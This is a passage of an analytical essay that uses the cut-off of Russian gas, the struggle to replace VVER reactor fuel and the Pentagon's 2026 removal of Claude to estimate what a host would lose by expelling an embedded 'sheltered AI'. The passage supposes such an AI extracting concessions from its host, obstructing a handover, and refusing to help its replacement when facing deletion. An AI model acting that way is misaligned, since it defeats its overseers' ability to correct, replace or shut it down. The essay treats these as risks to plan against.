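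Their calculation assumes that everything else would have stayed the same. If the whole EU had stopped buying in April, Germany's neighbours would have bid for the same replacement gas, although higher prices would also have led people to use less. Moll and colleagues accept that an earlier stop would probably have cost more. Germany would probably not have run out of gas, but the outcome doesn't show how much higher the bill would have been. Two of the researchers had also helped to write the forecast they were judging.

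They argue persuasively that the government overestimated the danger because officials asked the companies that had bet on Russian gas what losing it would do, and those companies gained if Germany kept buying. A host that asks its hospitals and its tax office whether they could manage without the AI may likewise overestimate the danger of losing it. Each office, like the owner of a furnace, would describe its own work and might overlook that another office or a contractor could do it.

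### What the replacement cost

Europe got through the winter by paying extremely high prices for extra LNG from cargoes meant for other markets. German spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4% at its peak. Since Germany produces hardly any gas, most of that increase went abroad.

In autumn 2022 the German government authorised up to 200 billion euros to protect households and firms from high energy prices, though it did not spend all of it. The state was mostly paying bills that its citizens would otherwise have paid, so this sum is not an extra loss on top of the expensive gas. But it did shift part of the cost of replacing Russian gas to the government budget.

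The design of the support mattered as much as the amount. For example, a household that used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year would have owed 2,500 euros for the same use at the new price of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. A price cap of 12 cents would have cut the bill to 1,200 euros, but the household would then have saved only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. Germany instead paid the household the 13-cent difference on 80% of its past use, or 1,040 euros, regardless of how much it burned now, so it still saved the full 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use.

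Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, considers this kind of policy essential to the mild outcome, because the forecasts assumed that people would keep facing high prices. The same would apply to an AI. Ministries have a reason to stop using the AI if the host compensates them according to how much they used it before the expulsion order, but compensation based on continued use would reward them for keeping it.

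### A binding law and an expensive substitute

The law of 2026 deals with the gas that remained. European Parliament's *Phasing out Russian natural gas imports* (2026) gives the dates:

- Imports under short-term contracts had to end on 25 April 2026 for LNG and 17 June 2026 for pipeline gas.
- Imports of LNG under long-term contracts must end by 1 January 2027.
- Imports of pipeline gas under long-term contracts must end by 30 September 2027, or by 1 November at the latest if countries are behind in filling their storage.

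The Commission can suspend the ban in an emergency, but only for four weeks. The law is also separate from the sanctions on Russia, so it would stay in force after a peace agreement. Both features make the ban a commitment of the kind Schelling described. It has already faced some pressure. American envoys suggested in September that an American intermediary could sell Russian gas to Europe, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TRT Haber's *AB'nin Rus gazından çıkış sürecinde ABD'ye bağımlılık riski büyüyor* (2026). The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, ruled out a return to Russian energy whatever the outcome of the peace talks, in an interview in Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026).

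The price of the substitute has proved unstable. The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 disrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. By late October, European gas cost more than 100 euros per megawatt-hour, up almost 200% since February, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Kurz vor Russland-LNG-Verbot* (2026). European buyers returned to Russian gas ahead of the coming import ban. Russian LNG imports fell in August to their lowest monthly level since the invasion, then rose 60% in September, according to Temnycky (2026), in *Ρωσικό LNG*. Euronews' *EU's Russian LNG bill hits €8.7 billion as import ban looms* (2026) reports that the EU paid €8.7 billion for gas from the Russian Arctic this year. Newmoney's *Ευρώπη* (2026) reports that this sum covers ten months and is 21% more than the estimated bill for all of 2025.

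The EU has not completely stopped buying Russian gas, and the ban on long-term contracts for Russian LNG will take effect in January, when replacement gas is unusually expensive. If governments keep to the ban then, that will be stronger evidence for the bill view than the adoption of the law was.

Replacing Russian gas has also made the EU more dependent on the United States, which supplied 57% of the EU's LNG imports in 2025. An analyst quoted by TRT Haber thinks that share could reach about 75% in 2027. In November, EU negotiators postponed new methane rules for imported fuel by two years after heavy lobbying by supplier countries, including the United States. This fits Hirschman's argument, since the EU now has fewer other sellers to turn to.

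### Why nuclear fuel was harder to replace

According to a Financial Times report relayed by Lenta.ua, EU countries paid Russia 22 billion euros for energy in 2024, of which only 700 million, about 3%, was for nuclear fuel. Yet nuclear fuel proved the hardest of these imports to give up.

The difficulty is with 19 reactors of a Soviet design, the VVER. According to an EU document carried by EU Monitor, most of the EU's nuclear operators can buy fuel from at least two suppliers, but VVER operators depended on a single fuel design from a single supplier. That supplier was TVEL, part of the Russian state company Rosatom.

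A reactor burns uranium in fuel assemblies, which are bundles of long metal rods filled with uranium pellets. VVER assemblies are hexagonal and most Western ones are square, so an assembly made for a French reactor will not fit in a VVER. Operators replace only part of the core each time they refuel, so a new design must also work next to the old one and let cooling water through at a similar rate. It must stay straight enough for the control rods to slide in. Engineers can check some of this only after the assembly has spent several years in a working reactor. A national regulator must also license the fuel for each plant.

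Westinghouse, an American company that makes nuclear fuel in Sweden, spent decades on an alternative to Russian fuel. Ukraine loaded its first six Westinghouse test assemblies in 2005. In 2012 engineers found damage in a later batch, and Westinghouse had to strengthen the design. A Ukrainian reactor first ran entirely on Westinghouse fuel in 2018. All nine of Ukraine's operating reactors now use some of it, and the country plans to use nothing else from 2028, according to Westinghouse (2026).

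The Czech nuclear plant at Temelín started up in 2000 with Westinghouse fuel, but assemblies bent and leaked, and the operator, ČEZ, switched to Russian fuel about ten years later. After Russia invaded Ukraine, ČEZ ordered from Westinghouse again. The first full deliveries came in 2025, but the fuel's licence was still pending in April 2026.

The table shows the status of the EU's 19 VVER reactors in April 2026 according to Westinghouse, which, as a supplier, has reason to present its progress favourably. Even by its account, only two reactors had Westinghouse fuel in regular use, and both still held Russian assemblies.

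| Country | VVER reactors | Progress with Westinghouse fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2 | Half the core of one reactor; test assemblies planned for the other |
| Finland | 2 | In use in one reactor since 2024 |
| Czech Republic | 6 | Delivered for both plants, not yet licensed |
| Slovakia | 5 | Licensing under way for two reactors |
| Hungary | 4 | Licensing begun; first delivery planned for 2028 |

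Bulgaria and Finland signed contracts with Westinghouse in late 2022 and loaded its fuel less than two years later. They could move that fast because Westinghouse had already made fuel for both types of VVER reactor. Designing and proving a substitute causes the long delay, and countries that order later can skip much of it.

*Update Report Russian Grip on EU Nuclear*, a survey of operators' contracts by Vienna's environmental ombudsman (Wiener Umweltanwaltschaft), suggests that the lower price of Russian fuel still keeps some operators from fully committing to a change.

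Another option may still leave Europe dependent on Russia. The French company Framatome plans to make VVER fuel in Europe under a Russian licence, but TVEL would remain both licence holder and technical subcontractor, according to The Brussels Times' *Does record-breaking uranium imports from Russia reveal Europe's continued energy vulnerability?* According to the same article, ending the dependence will take five to seven years, and Russia might stop deliveries first if the EU moved to stop imports abruptly.

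### Price and time are separate obstacles

Europe could replace most of its Russian gas within months if it paid enough. It could not replace the fuel for its Russian-designed VVER reactors that quickly, because no other supplier had a licensed product ready for most of them. Extra money could pay for more engineers and a larger factory, but it could not shorten a four-year test to one year.

The difference fits into the price of removal. Let T be the time until a substitute is ready, and S the time the host can manage on stocks or a fallback. Let D be the loss for each year after that without the function, and P everything else that changing supplier costs, including a dearer or worse replacement. If T is longer than S,

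R = P + D × (T − S)

and if the substitute is ready in time, R is simply P. For gas, P was very large and T was short. For VVER fuel, P is small, but T is so long that the second term can dominate.

Suppose an idle reactor would cost its owner 500 million euros a year and the new fuel would cost 50 million more in total. If the new fuel is four years away, R is 1.05 billion euros for an owner with two years' stock and 50 million for an owner with four years' stock. *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia* reports that European utilities bought more Russian fuel in 2023 to build a reserve that would last until alternatives were licensed. That year, their preparations to leave Russia looked like growing dependence on it. Russian enrichment work for EU utilities then fell by 47% in 2024.

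### Which obstacle a host would face

A host that can choose among several capable AI systems, as the Pentagon could in 2026, is closer to the gas buyer. It may pay more or get slightly worse service, but it can order a replacement straight away. If only one capable system is available, the host is closer to the owner of a VVER, because it has to wait until somebody builds a second system, then test it in the tax office and the power grid before relying on it.

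This host would be worse off than the reactor owner in one respect, because it could not stockpile next year's tax assessments or grid decisions the way a utility can store fuel assemblies for years. S therefore has to come from trained people and older systems, and it shrinks as the host gives them up.

The gas model is also little help to a host in this position. In the model, an economy copes fairly well with losing a fifth of something it spends little on, but expelling the only capable AI takes away all of it at once. The loss also depends on the share of spending. If gas had made up 2% of German spending instead of 1%, the 20% shortage would have reduced output by 4.5% instead of 2.7%. A host that spends more on AI each year would likewise face a growing loss.

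For an AI, a second fuel supplier would be another system that already does part of the same live work. A downloaded model untested on the host's tax records is more like a signed contract with Westinghouse. The Bulgarian reactor with a mixed core is a better pattern, because its operators learn how the new fuel behaves while the old fuel is still in the core. The host would also need enough servers for the second system to take over all the work, just as Westinghouse is adding a factory to raise its output by half.

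The second system would have to be independent of the first. If the sheltered AI wrote the second system's code, produced its training data or checks its answers, the host has repeated Framatome's arrangement. Judging by the Czech experience, the host must also keep using the second system, even in years when the first is cheaper and works better. Otherwise it may have to test and approve the alternative again.

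Suppose a host would lose 6 billion dollars a year without the AI's work, could manage for six months with its remaining staff, and would need three years to obtain and approve a substitute. If P is 1 billion, R is 16 billion. A tested second system that could take over within six months would reduce R to 1 billion. If h, the harm the host expects from keeping the AI, is also 1 billion, the most the AI could extract falls from 15 billion to zero. The host could spend several hundred million a year on the second system and still be better off than by giving in to one large demand.

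It should also have the second system ready before it threatens to replace the first. If the AI can obstruct the handover, announcing the replacement early is as risky as telling Russia that its fuel is unwelcome while the reactors still need it.

### The objection that Europe had friends

European countries found substitutes partly because friendly states wanted to sell to them. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025) notes that Norway replaced Russia as the largest supplier, while the United States led a growing LNG trade. Germany could use Dutch and Belgian LNG terminals before it had any of its own. In nuclear fuel, the American government supported Westinghouse's early work in Ukraine.

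The host of a sheltered AI may have no such help. If other governments forbid their companies to sell models or advanced chips to the host, T could be very long and P very high, even though good substitutes exist elsewhere.

The objection is serious, although governments that want the AI gone have a reason to supply a replacement. The host might fear that those governments would later raise the replacement's price or cut it off, and American lobbying over methane rules shows that even a friendly supplier uses its position as leverage.

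A host could reduce that risk by insisting on a replacement model it can run on its own servers and testing it before giving up the old one. An open model could be run this way, though a host under sanctions would still need enough chips. If it has neither the chips nor a government willing to sell them, it can take little reassurance from the European cases, and how much it would lose by removing the AI depends almost entirely on how long its own people can do the work.

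## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026 the American government ordered the Pentagon to phase out Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that its staff were using for intelligence work. Just over seven months later, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude. This case is closer to the expulsion of a sheltered AI than the telecom and energy cases are, because people had built their work around Claude and many of them thought it was better than its rivals. But other companies were ready to sell the Pentagon similar models.

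### The dispute and the two rulings

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons on their own. The Pentagon replied that a vendor must not insert itself into the chain of command by restricting lawful uses, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

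He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during an important operation.

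The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

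### How Claude became embedded

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced kind, on classified government networks. It later told the appeals court that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The earlier date may refer to other agencies. Claude had therefore been embedded for between about one year and 20 months when the order came.

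For nearly all of that time, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its most important use was in the Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. Analysts viewed satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then passed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. These details come from a BBC report of 5 October, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished.

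The Pentagon's programmers relied on Claude too. Many wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and some had built agents that searched large amounts of data. According to a March Reuters report in Air Force Times, Maven contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code.

The Pentagon had given Claude a limited role. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that it sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The older software kept working without Claude, so an analyst who lost it could still search the same data, but more slowly.

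### From the order to the announcement

Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military kept using Claude in the war. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations to a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

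Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. A contractor told Reuters that career technology staff "hate this move" because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still creating workflows with it. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Telecom operators who doubt a removal deadline have the same incentive to delay.

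The bet was reasonable in March. On March 26, the California judge temporarily blocked the government-wide ban, and the agency that buys for much of the civilian government put Anthropic back on its lists. The Pentagon's removal continued because it was also based on the second law, but for several months Pentagon staff had good reason to wonder whether the order would last.

Other staff complied before they had a replacement. An official told Reuters that people who had previously asked Claude to search large datasets were doing it by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

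In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", a statement it also gave to the trade publication MeriTalk.

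| Forecast made in 2026 | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February: handover within six months | Hegseth | The Pentagon declared the removal complete after 220 days, just over seven months |
| March: more than a month before Iran operations could start to move | Stanley | BBC sources said Claude was still in use there in late September |
| March: 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | The removal took about seven months |
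| September: complete by the end of the month | Michael | The announcement came on 5 October |

The removal overran Hegseth's deadline by 39 days, about a fifth of the time allowed. It took between a third and two thirds as long as the period of embedding. That is a wide range, and the ratio was no more reliable for BT's removal of Huawei.

The longest forecast was not necessarily wrong. Saunders was talking about how long it takes to certify a replacement system, while the Pentagon announced only that it had stopped using Claude. An office could stop using Claude by going back to spreadsheets, so the removal could have been complete in October even if some replacements had not yet been approved.

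### Whether Claude had really gone

Michael also told the reporters in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, said Claude was still widely used in the last week of September, in intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Several said it was embedded in Maven.

The two accounts overlap a little. Michael conceded that about a tenth of the work had not yet moved, and Claude might have been doing intelligence work somewhere other than Maven. But a tenth is hard to reconcile with "widely used", unless that tenth involved heavy use. Michael also didn't say whether he was measuring systems, users or requests to the model, and ninety per cent of each could be a very different amount of work.

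Neither side is neutral. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so a quick and painless removal would reflect well on him. Many of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and any who had helped install Claude might stress how much the Pentagon needed it. An independent count of which systems used Claude on which date would settle the matter, but neither side has produced one.

The disagreement changes the estimate of how long removal took in Maven, where Claude mattered most. If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven had moved off Claude by about 10 July, no more than four and a half months after the order. If Claude was still running there in late September, the move was unfinished after seven months. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". She may be right even if Michael is right about Maven, since something kept the Pentagon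 from finishing the removal by August.

Michael later made the end date less clear as well. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", and added that the same went for its supply chain and for the uses that Anthropic refuses. That is narrower than the October statement, and would allow for Claude still being used in an office that does other work. Seven months is therefore a fair estimate for removing Claude from military operations, but may be too short for the whole department.

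The exception may be Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. A BBC source said that Pentagon employees used them throughout the dispute. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", which the whole government was handling. If the Pentagon did continue using Mythos, it gave up the older product but kept the newer one, which its other suppliers might not have matched.

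### What took seven months

The Pentagon spent part of the removal period finding out where Claude was being used. It ordered its contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic's products, which suggests that it had no complete list of its own.

The replacements then needed security approval. OpenAI agreed to a deal for classified work within hours of Claude's expulsion, but the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI's models for that work more than three months later. As with Westinghouse's reactor fuel, the replacement still had to be tested after the contract was signed, though the testing took months instead of years.

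Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven with another model and rebuild parts of the software. Programmers who switched to another company's agents lost the agents they had built. *Scientific American* expected the change to be hardest on the people who used Claude most, because they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew its weaknesses best. Although they were the Pentagon's most skilled users, they needed retraining.

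The war slowed Claude's removal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March that it was a priority not to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations. The Pentagon evidently agreed, because it kept using Claude in those operations after calling Anthropic a security risk. It could have switched Claude off sooner and accepted slower analysis. The Pentagon took seven months because it was unwilling to interrupt the war, and a government facing a more alarming fault would probably have moved faster and suffered more disruption.

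### What made the removal possible

The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude. In the week of the order, xAI became the second company approved for classified use, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI products from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. Some of the work of replacing Claude had therefore begun before anyone ordered it, so the seven months understate how long the replacement would have taken from scratch.

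The substitutes seem to have improved as the removal went on. In March one contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok far faster than either. Michael had an obvious reason to praise the replacements, but he and the contractor could both have been right, because all these companies released new models between March and September. In that case, much of the loss in performance lasted only until the next release. Phasing out equipment as it wears out saves a telecom operator money, and a phase-out may also benefit an AI customer if rival models are improving.

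Customers that already used several models expected less disruption. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that an investor in defence start-ups said within days that ten of his companies had backed off Claude for defence work and were replacing it. These were statements of intent, and the start-ups are much smaller than the Pentagon. But Michael also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model, whether or not it had quarrelled with the supplier.

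### What it cost

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the cost of the removal. Saunders spoke of "a substantial cost" without giving a number. Anthropic's contract capped the Pentagon's payments for the service at 200 million dollars, but little can be inferred from that about the cost of leaving it. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than a billion dollars, most of it presumably for things other than Claude.

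The largest cost may be lost staff time, which may never appear in any budget because no supplier sends an invoice for it. If 10,000 people each lost three hours a week for 30 weeks, and an hour of their time costs 100 dollars, the loss would be 90 million dollars, almost half the ceiling of the contract. These inputs are invented, but they show how a department could honestly report a small bill for a removal that cost it a lot.

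One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email. The gap is one person's estimate and has little to do with which model the platform runs. But it suggests that a replacement of equal quality can still leave people much less productive until somebody rebuilds its connections to their other tools.

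### A believable threat that didn't work

The Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic before it did so. The threat was believable, since the Pentagon carried it out, but Anthropic still did not change its terms.

The condition L > R covers only the host's side, and the supplier may also prefer leaving to giving in. Anthropic could afford to leave because its contract was worth at most 1.4% of its annualized revenue, which was $14 billion that February and had passed $47 billion by May. The company says the blacklisting cost it billions in lost business, so the contract's value understates its loss. It also gained customers, with more than a million people a day signing up for Claude in the first week of March.

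If expulsion meant being shut down, a sheltered AI would have much more at stake than Anthropic did. A believable threat might therefore influence it more than the Pentagon's threat influenced Anthropic, provided the AI minds being shut down at all.

The Pentagon's gain from removing Claude is less clear. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits may differ from Anthropic's in practice. OpenAI had agreed to any lawful use before it amended its deal, and Michael accuses Anthropic of forbidding more than the two uses it names, including weapons development. But if the two companies' limits are much the same, the Pentagon expelled Anthropic and still made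 most of the concession it had refused to make.

In that case, the explanation is mostly K, the cost of backing down. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, and a retreat would have encouraged other suppliers to set their own conditions. The California judge found that the designation was meant to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted the security argument, under which L was high from the start. A host with either motive would be harder to coerce than a comparison of financial costs suggests.

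### Two readings of the seven months

On the bill view, the removal was a success. The Pentagon removed a product that many of its staff preferred, during a war, and missed its deadline by less than six weeks. By comparison, American carriers are still removing Huawei equipment more than six years after Congress passed the law. Some of the predictions that removing Claude would be painful came from contractors and staff who wanted to keep it, much as the most pessimistic forecasts about Russian gas came from the companies buying it.

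Supporters of the hollow-threat view can point out that the removal took longer than planned even under favourable conditions. Claude had been in place for less than two years, and several companies with models of similar quality wanted the work. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept depending in combat on a supplier that it had told the courts might sabotage it. If that danger had been real and immediate, a seven-month removal would have come far too late.

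The bill view explains more of what happened. Substitutes were ready within months, and spreadsheets helped the Pentagon manage in the meantime, so R stayed close to the ordinary cost of changing supplier. The Pentagon's experience does not test the hollow-threat view's claims about hosts that would wait much longer for a substitute and cope less well without one.

### How a sheltered AI would differ

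A sheltered AI would be easier to expel than Claude in one respect, because it probably couldn't sue, and officials would have less reason to wait for a judge to restore it. Contractors whose business depended on the AI might sue in its place.

The others would make it harder:

- Anthropic offered the Pentagon a smooth transition in March, even while preparing to sue it. A sheltered AI facing deletion might have no reason to help with the handover.
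- There might be no rival. The Pentagon needed over three months to get from OpenAI's deal to the later stages of testing, with a finished model in hand. A host without a supplier would have to obtain a model before that work could begin.
- The AI's role would be far larger than analysis. Claude gave information to people who then made the decisions, and the older software underneath it still worked. A host that had handed its tax office or power grid to the AI might have neither safeguard.

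An AI with a larger role would also take more work to remove. The Pentagon is one department, though a very large one. If a host could retest only one ministry at a time and each took seven months, ten ministries would take almost six years. With enough testers, it could retest several at once, unless the ministries' systems depended on one another through the AI.

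## How fast AI becomes embedded, and how fast people lose the skills to do without it

The Pentagon had used Claude for less than two years when it ordered the removal, while BT had bought from Huawei for 15 years. Neither period shows how quickly people came to depend on the supplier. How quickly a host becomes reliant on an AI depends on how fast the AI takes over public functions and how fast the people who used to perform them lose the ability to do so. If those people keep their skills for many years after the changeover, the host still has a fallback during that time.

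### Slow and fast adopters

American firms as a group are adopting AI slowly. In the Census Bureau's business survey, 18% used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper. Tran (2026) reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share was 22% by the end of July. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau previously asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

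Surveys of workers give higher figures. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of workers used generative AI on the job in November 2025. Gallup found that 52% used some form of AI at work in the second quarter of 2026, though only 15% did so daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Some of these workers are employed by firms that have not formally adopted AI. A ministry could likewise come to rely on a sheltered AI before any minister decided that it should.

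Anthropic is an extreme case of fast adoption. Before the company released its programming tool in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its own software. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That is a gain of about five percentage points a month, compared with just over half a point for American firms.

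The comparison is rough because the Census Bureau counts firms that use AI at all, while Anthropic measured how much of one kind of its own work AI does. Anthropic's figures are also self-reported, and it sells the product. Still, the figures suggest that an organisation with skilled staff and few internal obstacles can hand most of a core task to AI in little more than a year.

The Pentagon's adoption of AI shows how fast a government can move when its leaders want to. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that about 80,000 of its staff used commercial AI tools in December 2025, when it launched a platform called GenAI.mil, and that 1.5 million did by June. By the end of August the platform had 1.7 million users, roughly half of the department (Fortune, 2026). Growth slowed from almost 240,000 users a month at first to about 80,000. Much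 of the early growth probably came from giving everyone access at once, which thousands of separate firms cannot do.

AI use is less uniform across the rest of the American government. Federal agencies listed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI in 2025, 70% more than the year before. But over three years, five large agencies accounted for more than half of the listed uses, and 11 small agencies reported only 2% of the 2025 total. These inventories count every use equally, whether it is a tool that drafts reports or the system federal prisons are developing to assign inmates to security levels.

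### Why use is not dependence

A firm that uses AI to polish its advertisements counts as an adopter, but it could stop immediately. Among the firms in the Census survey that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks people still performed. About half appeared not to use it for any of the tasks listed in the survey, according to Tran. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI, so most of the people who could take over the work again still worked there.

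Goldman Sachs found a similar gap among small businesses that had been through its training programme, though their owners are hardly typical. In August 2026, 86% of them used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

The Pentagon's numbers need the same caution. Staff used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents by April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), but in September one of Vincent's sources could not build agents on it. Perhaps access varied, or the 100,000 included very simple tools. Either way, the number of agents is a poor guide to how much work would stop without them.

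Asking businesses about losing access to AI comes closer to measuring dependence. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 78% of small businesses using AI thought limits on access would slow their growth and 75% thought they would hurt profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. But these figures are owners' predictions, and a business can grow more slowly and still operate.

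The direct way to measure dependence is to turn the AI off for a while and count what people can still do. Suppose a benefits office handled 1,000 claims a day before it had AI and handles 3,000 with it. On a test day without the AI, the remaining staff manage 400. Of the 2,600 claims a day the office has lost, 2,000 are what the AI added and 600 are claims the office could handle before it had AI. Losing the 2,000 returns the office to a level of service the public once tolerated, but losing the other 600 takes it below anything it has had to cope with before.

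Repeating the test every year would show whether the 400 was falling, even if use of the AI stayed constant. The host should also record errors and how long staff take to get back to 1,000, since a single day of manual work could leave out the hard cases. Announcing the test well in advance would make the office look more resilient than it is.

By this standard, Anthropic's dependence on Claude is uncertain. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If engineers lost Claude but could still work as they did in 2024, the company would return to a level at which it used to function. But they would have to maintain much more code, most of which they did not write. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything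 breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Claude also checks proposed code for defects, so the company would lose those checks as well as its main source of new code.

### What doctors could do without the AI

The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The date determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

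The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a plausible range for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous.

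The study was observational, so other changes during those months could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. The doctors could also use the AI on other days.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

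| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the removal than before the AI arrived. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did few examinations after the removal, which raised the group's overall rate. For experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a modest loss is possible. The Polish study's estimate, a 31% fall, lies just outside that range, but it is for adenomas rather than polyps.

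The results may be compatible, for two reasons. A doctor who has the AI every other day may get into the habit of waiting for its markers, and lose the habit once they are gone for good. The Norwegian system also gave experienced doctors no measurable help, so they had little reason to rely on it. If the first explanation is right, expelling an AI would damage skills less than the Polish figures suggest, because expulsion, like the Norwegian design, removes the AI for good.

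Smaller studies also tend to be reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) assessed six doctors working independently and found that those who had trained with AI did better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal.

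None of this shows what happens after ten years, or when an AI does the whole job. The doctors had used AI for months, and they still guided the camera and made the decisions. A tax assessor whose cases all go to the AI gets no practice.

### A model of skill without practice

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model of that situation. Let s be people's skill, from 0 to 1, and x the share of the work they give to the AI. Skill changes at the rate

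ds/dt = a(s + e)(1 − s)(1 − x) − b × s × x

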